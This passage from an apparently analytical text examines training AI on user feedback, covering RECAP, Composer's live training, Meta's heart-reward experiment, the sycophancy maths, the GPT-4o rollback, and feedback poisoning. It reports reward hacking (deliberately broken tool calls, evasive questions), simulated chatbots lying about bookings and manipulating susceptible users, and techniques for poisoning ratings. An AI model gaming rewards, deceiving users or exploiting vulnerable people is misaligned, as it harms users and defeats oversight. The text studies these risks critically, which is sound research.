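Amin and colleagues combine takeovers with reinforcement learning in a method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task many times, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert steps in during some of them. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. The method labels an action "positive" if the outlook improves more than expected after it, and "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on every recorded action together with its label, and during deployment it always receives the positive label. This allows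 the policy to learn from failed attempts without copying them.

Amin and colleagues treat every human correction as positive, assuming that experts always correct well, though they acknowledge this is only roughly true. Taking over disrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies, and even experts cannot teach subtle qualities such as speed this way. The researchers therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and leave the refinement to the robot's own practice.

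The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. On espresso and varied laundry, adding data from the robots' own attempts more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Box assembly had two rounds, each with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with takeovers. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

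These results don't isolate the value of the corrections. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts, with no takeovers, raised its success to 97%. Practice with a reliable success label was enough there, probably because the robot already folded the shirt correctly some of the time.

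The company evaluated its own system using success rate and completed tasks per hour, neither of which includes how often a person had to intervene. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting intervention rates and safety incidents alongside success. It also says that collecting data in batches, as RECAP does, lets developers test each new policy independently before the robot uses it.

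Expert attention is limited, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, generate the corrections automatically. For a state in a failed attempt, their program finds a similar-looking state from about the same stage of a successful attempt. It uses this match to propose several alternative actions, predicts the result of each with a learned world model, and keeps the action with the best predicted progress as a training example. Average success on seven real tasks with two robots rose from 40% for plain cloning to 81%, though part of that gain came from additional experience. A fairer comparison used the same models and attempts on five of the tasks. Training on the generated corrections led to 85.3% success, against 70.7% for training on imagined rollouts.

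Keeping the action with the highest predicted score also favours actions that the world model overrates, so some corrections may be wrong, and no expert has checked them. The program skips states that have no good match among the successes, and these probably include the strangest and most dangerous ones. The method saves the expert's time, but the robot still has to fail in the real world first.

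## User reactions as a reward signal

When Amin and colleagues trained robots to fold laundry and make espresso, a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure. A company with a deployed agent can collect judgements far more cheaply, because users already react to the agent's work. They click a thumbs-up, complain, ask again, or delete what the agent wrote, though most of them are trying to get something done rather than grade the agent.

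### Turning reactions into numbers

The developer first assigns each reaction a score, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. A second model can estimate from a user's reply whether the user sounds dissatisfied. For a coding agent, a program can check later whether an edit is still in the codebase. Most responses get no explicit rating, so developers often train a *reward model* to predict how users would react to any response, and use its prediction as the reward.

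These numbers might measure four different things. Suppose a coding agent speeds up a slow login page by removing the limit on password attempts.

- *Momentary approval* is whether the user likes the result at first sight. The page is fast, so the user accepts the edit.
- *Considered approval* is whether the user would still approve after reading the change and thinking about it. Many programmers would not.
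- *Benefit to the user* is whether the user ends up better off. A break-in six months later would cost the user money, even if they never learn what caused it.
- *Benefit to others* includes the customers whose accounts the intruder opens. They never used the agent and can't rate it.

| Reaction | What it mostly measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Momentary approval | Most satisfied users don't click, and flattery can earn clicks |
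| Dissatisfied reply | Momentary disapproval | A user who gives up sends no reply |
| Edit still in place later | Some considered approval | People keep code they have never read |
| User comes back | Habit, and perhaps benefit | A dependent user also comes back |

Every one of these reactions is a proxy reward, and none of them measures benefit to others.

### Composer's results and its two reward hacks

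Each round of Cursor's live training for Composer takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens of user interactions. For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report an *A/B test*, which gives different users different versions and compares the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

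The first two changes both suggest improvement, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned to discourage complaints. They are small, though, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The third is a change in speed, not in code quality.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first exploited the way Cursor handled tool calls, the structured requests Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to send one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then never counted against it.

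Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer would fail at a certain kind of task 80% of the time. An honest attempt then gets an average reward of −0.6. An attempt with a broken call is discarded and gets no reward, so training doesn't make it less likely. As training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely, some of their probability can shift to broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

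The second hack was harder to separate from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward, asking another question never became worse than editing. Without a change to the reward, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

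### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, whereas real users want working software and will object, which helps reveal the flaw the model tried to exploit. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

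That last step is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether the "if" condition holds. Both of Composer's hacks worked by keeping failures out of the reward. A broken tool call may have annoyed users, but the training program had discarded the example. Cursor discovered the second hack only through its own monitoring of editing rates.

The argument is weaker still for harms that users can't see. Suppose users keep 90% of careful edits. They would keep 95% of quick edits that omit a security check, because these are shorter, except that anyone who notices the omission removes the edit. If a share n of users notice before the company stops collecting reactions, users keep

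0.95 × (1 − n)

of the quick edits. If 10% notice, the figure is 85.5% and training favours the careful edit. If only 2% notice, it is 93.1% and training favours the quick one. The threshold is about 5.3%. The size of the eventual damage doesn't appear in the calculation, so a flaw that exposes a million customers earns the same reward as one that exposes nobody.

Longer tasks might make user reactions a better reward signal. Jackson and colleagues expect future users to return to an agent after several hours and judge a complete result, which should give rarer but clearer feedback. This would catch more of the faults that appear when somebody runs the program, but not those exposed only by an attack.

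Some users do test chatbots for flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit community about ChatGPT. Users detected flattery by comparing ChatGPT with other chatbots, asking it about things they already knew, or pretending to be somebody else. One startup founder proposed deliberately bad business ideas and found that it supported them all.

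These tests require suspicion and often prior knowledge, which people asking for advice may lack. The sample also leaves out everyone who never noticed the flattery, since they had no reason to post about it. Some users who were isolated or dealing with trauma sought affirmation. Their positive ratings could be sincere and still teach a model to agree when it shouldn't.

### Learning from consequences

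Reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make a more ambitious case for this kind of training in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an agent's action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment after the agent has acted. For example, an expert who approves a cake recipe is prejudging it, but a user's report that the cake was tasty can serve as a grounded reward.

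Since no single measurement captures everything a user might want, Silver and Sutton propose learning at two levels:

1. A neural network combines signals from the environment into a reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.
2. The agent learns by trial and error to increase that reward.
3. The user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network that calculates the reward.

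A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of independent learning. If the fitness agent raised the step count by sending an injured user on long walks, the user's complaints would reduce the weight of steps in its reward.

This proposal addresses a weakness in live feedback. A developer learns more from a program crash next month than from a user's click today, provided the developer can trace the crash to the right edit. But Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded signals include likes as well as exam results and health measurements, so a grounded reward can still measure only momentary approval. User satisfaction is also the top-level goal in their scheme. If an agent can raise satisfaction by flattery, the step meant to correct a bad reward can make it worse. Silver and Sutton argue for a research direction and don't test the two-level scheme.

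### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of optimizing directly for user reactions. They worked with Meta's AI chatbot, whose users can attach a heart emoji to a response. Only about 0.1% of responses receive one. The team labelled those responses 1 and all others 0, so the zeros include both bad responses and good ones that users didn't mark.

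They trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart, using a million examples in which hearts were over-represented at 10%. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, none optimized for hearts, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts from real users. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test.

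| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The increases are 9.7% and 28%. The 95% interval for the 9.7% increase runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

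The rise in "bye" reflects people's habit of adding a heart to close a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every turn. In one example, a model optimized for hearts answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. As with the driver who brakes when the brake light comes on, the farewell accompanies a satisfying conversation but doesn't cause it. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

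A reward model that had predicted hearts almost perfectly for ordinary chatbots therefore became less reliable once training optimized for its scores. Hearts rose by 28% even though the hack was plain to see, so users did not penalize it enough in their reactions to matter. The researchers found the hack by reading conversations and counting words.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with whether people keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But someone who already likes chatbots may give more hearts and come back more often. Even if hearts caused people to return, that would not show that the conversations were good for them.

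The reward model also sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot turns down their request. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell in both heart-trained versions. The team's claim to have maintained helpfulness and safety may be reasonable for the moderate version but is hard to accept for the aggressive one. They suggest counting hearts only when a response also scores well for helpfulness, so that hearts would no longer reward unprompted goodbyes.

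### How training amplifies agreement

Most of the change at Meta was a more cheerful tone. *Sycophancy* is more serious because the model agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. A standard formula shows how a modest preference for agreement can change behaviour a lot.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model:

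E[ r(x, y) ] − w · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward and w the weight of the KL penalty on changed response probabilities. If training reaches the exact optimum, the solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / w )

Suppose a user states a false belief, the reference model agrees with it 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 1 point more than every correcting one. If w is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to about 3.17, so the trained model agrees 76% of the time. The rate would be 54% with w = 1 and 96% with w = 0.25.

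The final rate also depends on the starting rate. If the reference model is confident of the facts and agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward and penalty raise the rate to about 7%.

In reality, agreeing responses don't all receive the same score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/w) over the reference model's agreeing responses to a prompt, and M_correct the same average over its correcting responses. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by M_agree / M_correct, so sycophancy on that prompt increases exactly when

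M_agree > M_correct

When the penalty is strong and training changes the model only slightly, this depends on which kind of response has the higher average reward. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose all correcting responses score 0, nine in ten agreeing responses score −0.5, and the tenth scores 2 because it is unusually charming. Agreement then scores −0.25 on average. With w = 5, the model's rate of agreement falls from 30% to 29%. With w = 0.5, it instead rises to 71%, even though agreement has the lower average score.

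### Where the preference for agreement comes from

A reward model typically learns from people's choices between paired responses. Shapira and colleagues show that only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response matter. For each such pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that people choose the agreeing response. If the average is positive and the reward model can fit people's preferences exactly, agreement receives a higher average reward than correction.

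The reward can favour correction even when people prefer the agreeing response in most pairs. Suppose people choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that response is absurd. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are then about −0.28, so the reward favours correction.

To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the team generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. Publicly available reward models gave correcting responses the higher average score on most prompts, but favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of them. The researchers then drew several responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the average scores predicted, drawing more responses made agreement more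 common on the prompts where the reward models favoured it and less common on the rest.

Live feedback may be especially prone to this bias because the person who states the belief also judges the answer. Someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the response that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that letting people rate answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than using separate raters, but don't test this.

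*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. The study examined three datasets of human choices and separated appropriate agreement, such as confirming a true claim, from agreement with a claim that called for correction. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

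| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open platform | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is justified. This counts against the common claim that people simply reward flattery. But the largest figure in the table is for real users judging answers about false moral or interpersonal claims, which is worrying for a company that trains on live reactions. The datasets differ in their instructions and types of conversation, so comparing them can't settle the conjecture.

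### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief:

penalty = w · log( M_agree / M_correct ), or 0 if this is negative

In the first example, the penalty is 0.5 × 2, or 1 point, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing and brings the agreement rate back from 76% to 30%. The team proves that, of all models that agree no more than the reference model does, the one produced with this penalty is closest to the model that ordinary training would produce. The penalty therefore preserves as much as possible of what else the model learned. Because calculating it separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, the team also derives a version with one penalty for all prompts.

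The method does not address the original 30%. It also needs a detector that recognizes both explicit and implicit agreement, and a way to tell which beliefs are false. Identifying false beliefs is feasible for trivia questions, but much harder when a user asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister. Training could also teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. The team didn't train a model with its correction, though it cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy.

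### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

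OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

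The earlier formula shows, with invented numbers, how strong this effect can be. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a false belief 1 point below correction, and user ratings score it 1 point above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, agreement scores 0.6 points lower than correction overall. With a base rate of 30% and w = 0.5, training lowers the rate of agreement to about 11%. If the primary signal has only 40% of the weight, agreement scores 0.2 points higher and training raises the rate to about 39%. OpenAI released no figures and describes its analysis as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

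Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. In this case, users' momentary approval was clearly misleading. The case also gives Cursor's argument some support, because user feedback helped reveal the problem within three days, although everyone had the update by then.

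OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. The first change makes the reward depend more on users' considered approval and less on their momentary approval, but a user can stay satisfied for months with advice that harms them.

The second account also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since measured a related effect in 14 models, where placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A reward that favours agreement can therefore do more harm in an assistant that has information about the user.

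### Manipulating only susceptible users

An assistant that knows its users could also learn to treat some of them worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with the users, another model produced the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained the chatbot to favour the kinds of response that had received a thumbs-up.

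When all users gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use in people who wanted approval for their wishes. A booking assistant whose tool kept failing told users that their tickets were booked, since the users couldn't see the error.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. It would have lost approval from the other 98% if it had encouraged everyone, so it earned the most reward by treating the two groups differently. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say that the exploitable users were gullible.

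Such a model is hard to detect because failures this rare barely change an average score. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the therapy model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no worse than the original. The model's written reasoning wasn't reliable evidence either, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Two safeguards had mixed results. Adding standard safety data to each training round improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about tickets, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

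Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They acknowledge that their simulated users aren't representative of real ones and that one of their four settings was unrealistic. In that setting, users who took up a harmful habit on the chatbot's advice had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly.

In 2026, Eshuijs and colleagues trained models that also learned to exploit simulated users, but the effect of model size varied with the setting, so the Gemma-2 results don't establish a general trend. The effects documented with real people are milder. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment also showed that real users' approval can reward flattery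 and empty pleasantries.

None of this evidence from real people tests whether a deployed model singles out a susceptible minority. Han and colleagues found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where emotionally dependent users might be most common. But they compared average reactions by type of conversation, and mistreating one user in fifty would barely change those averages. A direct test would give the model the same question from users with different histories and compare the answers. It should draw on the conversations used in training, which usually only the company has, because other prompts may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

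## Learning from users without supervision

*Unsupervised exposure* means letting a system learn from users, or act on them, while nobody checks what they teach it or how it affects them. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a therapy chatbot did well on standard tests while encouraging harmful behaviour in 2% of its simulated users. Someone would have had to read its conversations with those users to notice.

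Learning "without supervision" can refer to three separate gaps in oversight. Suppose children cheer whenever the cup robot races down the hall, and the developer counts cheering as a reward. If nobody reviews the feedback, racing enters the training data as good behaviour. If nobody reviews the updated model, every other customer's robot gets the faster behaviour untested. If nobody monitors the robot in use, the developer may not learn of the first collision until a parent reports it. Closing one gap doesn't close the others. Even a developer who reads every rating learns nothing about users who never leave one, and testing every update can still miss a fault that appears only around toddlers.

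In this section, "without supervision" means that nobody oversees the training. *Unsupervised learning* means finding patterns in data without labels, which a team can monitor closely. A model that trains unattended on thumbs-up ratings is still doing supervised learning in the technical sense, because the ratings are labels.

A fixed model in public use doesn't learn from users, because its weights don't change after release. People can provoke it into saying something vile without changing the model that the next visitor gets. Only the third gap, unwatched conversations, applies to it. Many assistants also keep a *memory*, a set of notes about one user that the program adds to that user's later conversations. False notes can mislead the assistant about that person for months without changing anyone else's answers, unless the developer later trains on the conversations. Asking the same question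 from a new account helps to show whether a change is limited to one user's memory. If a campaign by users has changed the answer there too, it has probably changed something that all users share.

### Tay and BlenderBot 3

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within hours, Tay was posting racist messages. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay first parroted users and later produced remarks of its own. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised and blamed a coordinated attack in which some users exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked.

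Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed, as PCWorld reported, that Tay both repeated a phrase when told to "repeat after me" and added it to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase on command requires no learning. The remarks Tay wasn't told to repeat are more consistent with learning from users, but they could also have come from its original training data or from the conversation it was answering. The case is therefore weak evidence about how a chatbot learns from strangers, though it is good evidence that they will organise to corrupt a public one within a day.

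Meta's BlenderBot 3 is much better documented. Meta opened it to adults in the United States in August 2022 and invited them to rate its messages with a thumbs up or down. News outlets soon reported offensive remarks by the bot. Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which it appeared to repeat an antisemitic stereotype about wealth. Futurism's *Chatty Cathy* claimed that the bot had learned to be racist within a weekend.

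Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) contradict this in the technical report, *BlenderBot 3*. They write that training on users' data would happen in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". The weekend's visitors were therefore talking to a fixed model with a memory for each user. Its remarks could have come from its training text, its web searches or the conversation itself. But Meta had encouraged the misunderstanding. In its launch post, Meta AI (2022) said that initial experiments showed the bot getting better and safer as more people interacted with it, whereas the feedback experiments in the technical report used paid crowdworkers in a controlled setting.

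In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained BlenderBot 3x, a later version of the chatbot, on its users' conversations from August to November 2022. They classed about 30% of the participants as adversarial or toxic. Even so, human judges rated 94.4% of the new version's responses as good, compared with 85.3% for the earlier one. Public feedback can therefore improve a model when somebody processes it first.

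The effect of user data depended on how it was processed. In tests on a smaller version of the bot, adding everything users typed to the training data lowered the quality score from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training on thumbs ratings predicted by a reward model raised the score to 90.4%, but the share of safe responses in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Adding examples of how to decline unsafe topics raised that share above 99%.

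### Poisoning through ratings

Most of BlenderBot's hostile users were probably amusing themselves. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what a user with a plan could do. Their simulated attacker had no access to the training data and could only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker used prompts that sometimes made the model state a chosen falsehood, then rated the false answers up and the true ones down. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings mixed with a public dataset of ordinary feedback.

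The researchers used 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned. After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal 65% of the time on two-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. These questions no longer contained the attacker's instructions, so the change would have affected every user. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack. As few as 100 poisoned examples had a measurable effect, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when the researchers mixed those 100 with 10,000 ordinary examples.

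The attack was less effective on open questions. After training on 200 poisoned examples, the model went back to its earlier answers about the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the falsehood appeared in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was easier to teach, and the model wrote the flawed pattern in 60% of open coding tasks after training on the standard number of poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a model's existing habit is easier than overwriting its knowledge. They tested open 7-billion-parameter models without filtering the feedback, so the results don't show that the attack would work on a commercial product.

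The training method also affects the result. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers with the better one marked, without a separate reward model. With DPO, Hillel and colleagues report a rate of only about 11% on the two-option questions, although they call the effects comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs so that a chosen topic would trigger a hostile opinion. The attack worked in 30% of cases on one model and 7% on another. Both models learned the poisoned preference for nearly all the training pairs, but it carried over only partly to new prompts. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), by contrast, poisoning 8% of the preferences reliably steered a small model that handles images and text, and the effect lasted through five passes over the data. The attackers in these two experiments prepared training pairs directly,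 which ordinary users cannot do.

### Why more honest data may not help

The results of Hillel and colleagues suggest that a few hundred false ratings can influence a model even when it learns from millions of users. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title. But Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a theoretical result that the number of poisoned pairs has to grow in proportion to the dataset.

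Their own analysis suggests how both can be right. They study an attacker who reverses some of the labels in a DPO dataset, and they assume a simplified kind of model. Training stops where the gradient, the combined pull of all the data on the model's weights, is zero. Reversing one label changes the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights. To make training stop at a model of the attacker's choosing, the changes have to cancel g†, the pull that the honest data would exert on that model. No single reversal can contribute more than 2β, where β is a setting of the training method, so

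number of reversed labels ≥ ‖g†‖ / 2β

If many honest comparisons contradict the attacker, each adds to g†, so the attacker needs more reversals as the dataset grows. But honest users have no reason to ask about an invented animal, so their ratings add almost nothing to g† in that direction. If this reading is right, a large user base protects common topics much better than obscure ones, and an attacker would do best to target a rare disease, a small company or a little-used software library.

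### When most raters are wrong

Poisoning assumes an honest majority with a hostile group inside it. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens when the majority itself rewards the wrong thing. They model the score from rater m as

score = true reward + bias of rater m + noise

Averaging many ratings reduces random noise but doesn't remove a bias that most raters share. In one test, an agent moves around a grid with a goal, pits of lava and a worthless square of "candy". The true reward for the candy is −0.1, but 80% of the raters score it at +10. The average score is about 8 and the median is 10, so both make the candy look valuable.

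A more refined method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each rater's reliability from how well they agree with the emerging consensus. It worked well when 20% of the raters were biased but failed once most were, because it mistook the honest raters for unreliable ones. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that an agent that learns successfully from such scores must keep losing true reward at a steady rate; more feedback makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer.

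Most of a product's users can be biased without being malicious. Honest people can prefer answers that repeat their misconceptions, as the previous section described, and on some questions most users may share the same misconception.

### How a model shapes its own teachers

The model can also help to create such a majority. Suppose 48% of a chatbot's users believe a falsehood, and everyone upvotes answers that match their beliefs. Correct answers still get slightly more upvotes. Now suppose the chatbot repeats the falsehood in half its answers, which persuades one in ten of the doubters who see it. That converts 2.6% of all users, and the believers become a majority of 50.6%. From then on, the falsehood gets more upvotes even though users rate honestly, and training makes the chatbot repeat it more often. The example assumes that correct answers persuade nobody; if they were as persuasive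 as the falsehood, the shares would barely change.

*The Like Trap* (2026) simulated an attacker who deliberately used a loop of this kind. AI agents played the users of a feed that recommended posts similar to those they had liked, and the attacker planted posts in five stages. The agents liked many first- and second-stage posts in the first 100 rounds, and the fifth-stage posts appeared mainly after that. The attacker didn't need to fake any ratings, because the agents' own likes led the feed from one stage to the next. People might get bored or suspicious sooner than these agents did.

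A developer who looks only at users' choices may be unable to detect the problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly picks among several options and remembers how each turned out. Suppose one option works 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. To this user, the option seems to work 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). The user therefore makes the same choices as an unbiased person for whom the option does work 70% of the time, and the developer cannot tell the two apart by observing more choices.

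Biechy and colleagues also analyse confirmation bias, where people discount an option's failures more heavily the more they already believe in it. They prove that such a user has a positive probability of staying with an inferior option forever. A developer can detect this bias by making the option fail several times in a row and checking whether the user gives it up. Causing failures on purpose may be acceptable for film recommendations, but hardly for someone who relies on a chatbot in a crisis. Asking people directly, or checking how things turned out for them, seems a better way to get the missing information.

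### Who is exposed before anyone notices

Many users who encounter faults don't report them. Crowdworkers who reviewed a sample of BlenderBot 3's messages judged 1.1% of them inappropriate, but users had flagged only 0.10%. A developer who relied on flags would therefore have missed more than 90% of the inappropriate messages. The flags were also unreliable, since the crowdworkers considered 46% of the messages flagged as inappropriate to be good.

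Children and people in distress are probably even less likely to flag a bad answer, because they may not recognize it as one. Meta required BlenderBot's users to be over 18, but relied on them to accept the terms. A child who accepted them would have been treated as an adult user, and the child's training data as an adult's. BlenderBot also had explicit checks for signs of intended self-harm, which triggered a prepared message. These checks can fail, but they don't depend on what earlier users liked.

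The withdrawn GPT-4o update is a documented case where learning from ratings may have contributed to this kind of risk. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users was in serious distress, up to half a million vulnerable people could have used the flattering version before OpenAI withdrew it. ChatGPT's memory sometimes increased the flattery, so personalisation may have made the problem worse for some of them.

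### Filtering out hostile users

The most direct defence is to discard feedback from people who seem to be misleading the system. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested such filtering on a small program that learns from users' labels to tell safe messages from toxic ones. Half the users were simulated trolls of several kinds. The filters train on part of the data, predict the labels of the rest, and treat a label as suspect if it contradicts the prediction. They can remove suspect labels, users with many suspect labels, or both. The table shows the error rates in percent.

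| Filter | No trolls | Trolls reverse most labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls send only toxic messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 | 21 | 21 |
| Suspect labels | 5 | 19 | 20 | 31 |
| Suspect users | 6 | 23 | 20 | 38 |
| Both | 5 | 12 | 10 | 28 |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Checking both labels and users worked best against most trolls and did little damage when there were none. The trolls in the last column all pushed in the same direction, as a coordinated group would. Against them, every filter in the table except the one with perfect knowledge was worse than no filter. The filter for suspect labels caught only 12% of their messages, and 71% of what it removed wasn't theirs.

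The filter can also remove correct labels from an honest minority. For example, a few users may recognize a coded insult that most people take for a harmless phrase. Because their labels contradict the program's prediction, the filter removes them. The program then becomes more confident that the phrase is safe, and these users look more suspicious each time they report it.

### Weighting raters by verified answers

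A developer can avoid relying on the majority by checking raters against answers that somebody has verified. In Ghasemi and Crowley's method, all raters start with equal weight. Whenever a verified score z is available, the program compares it with each rater's score y and updates that rater's weight w:

new w = w · exp(−η · |y − z|)

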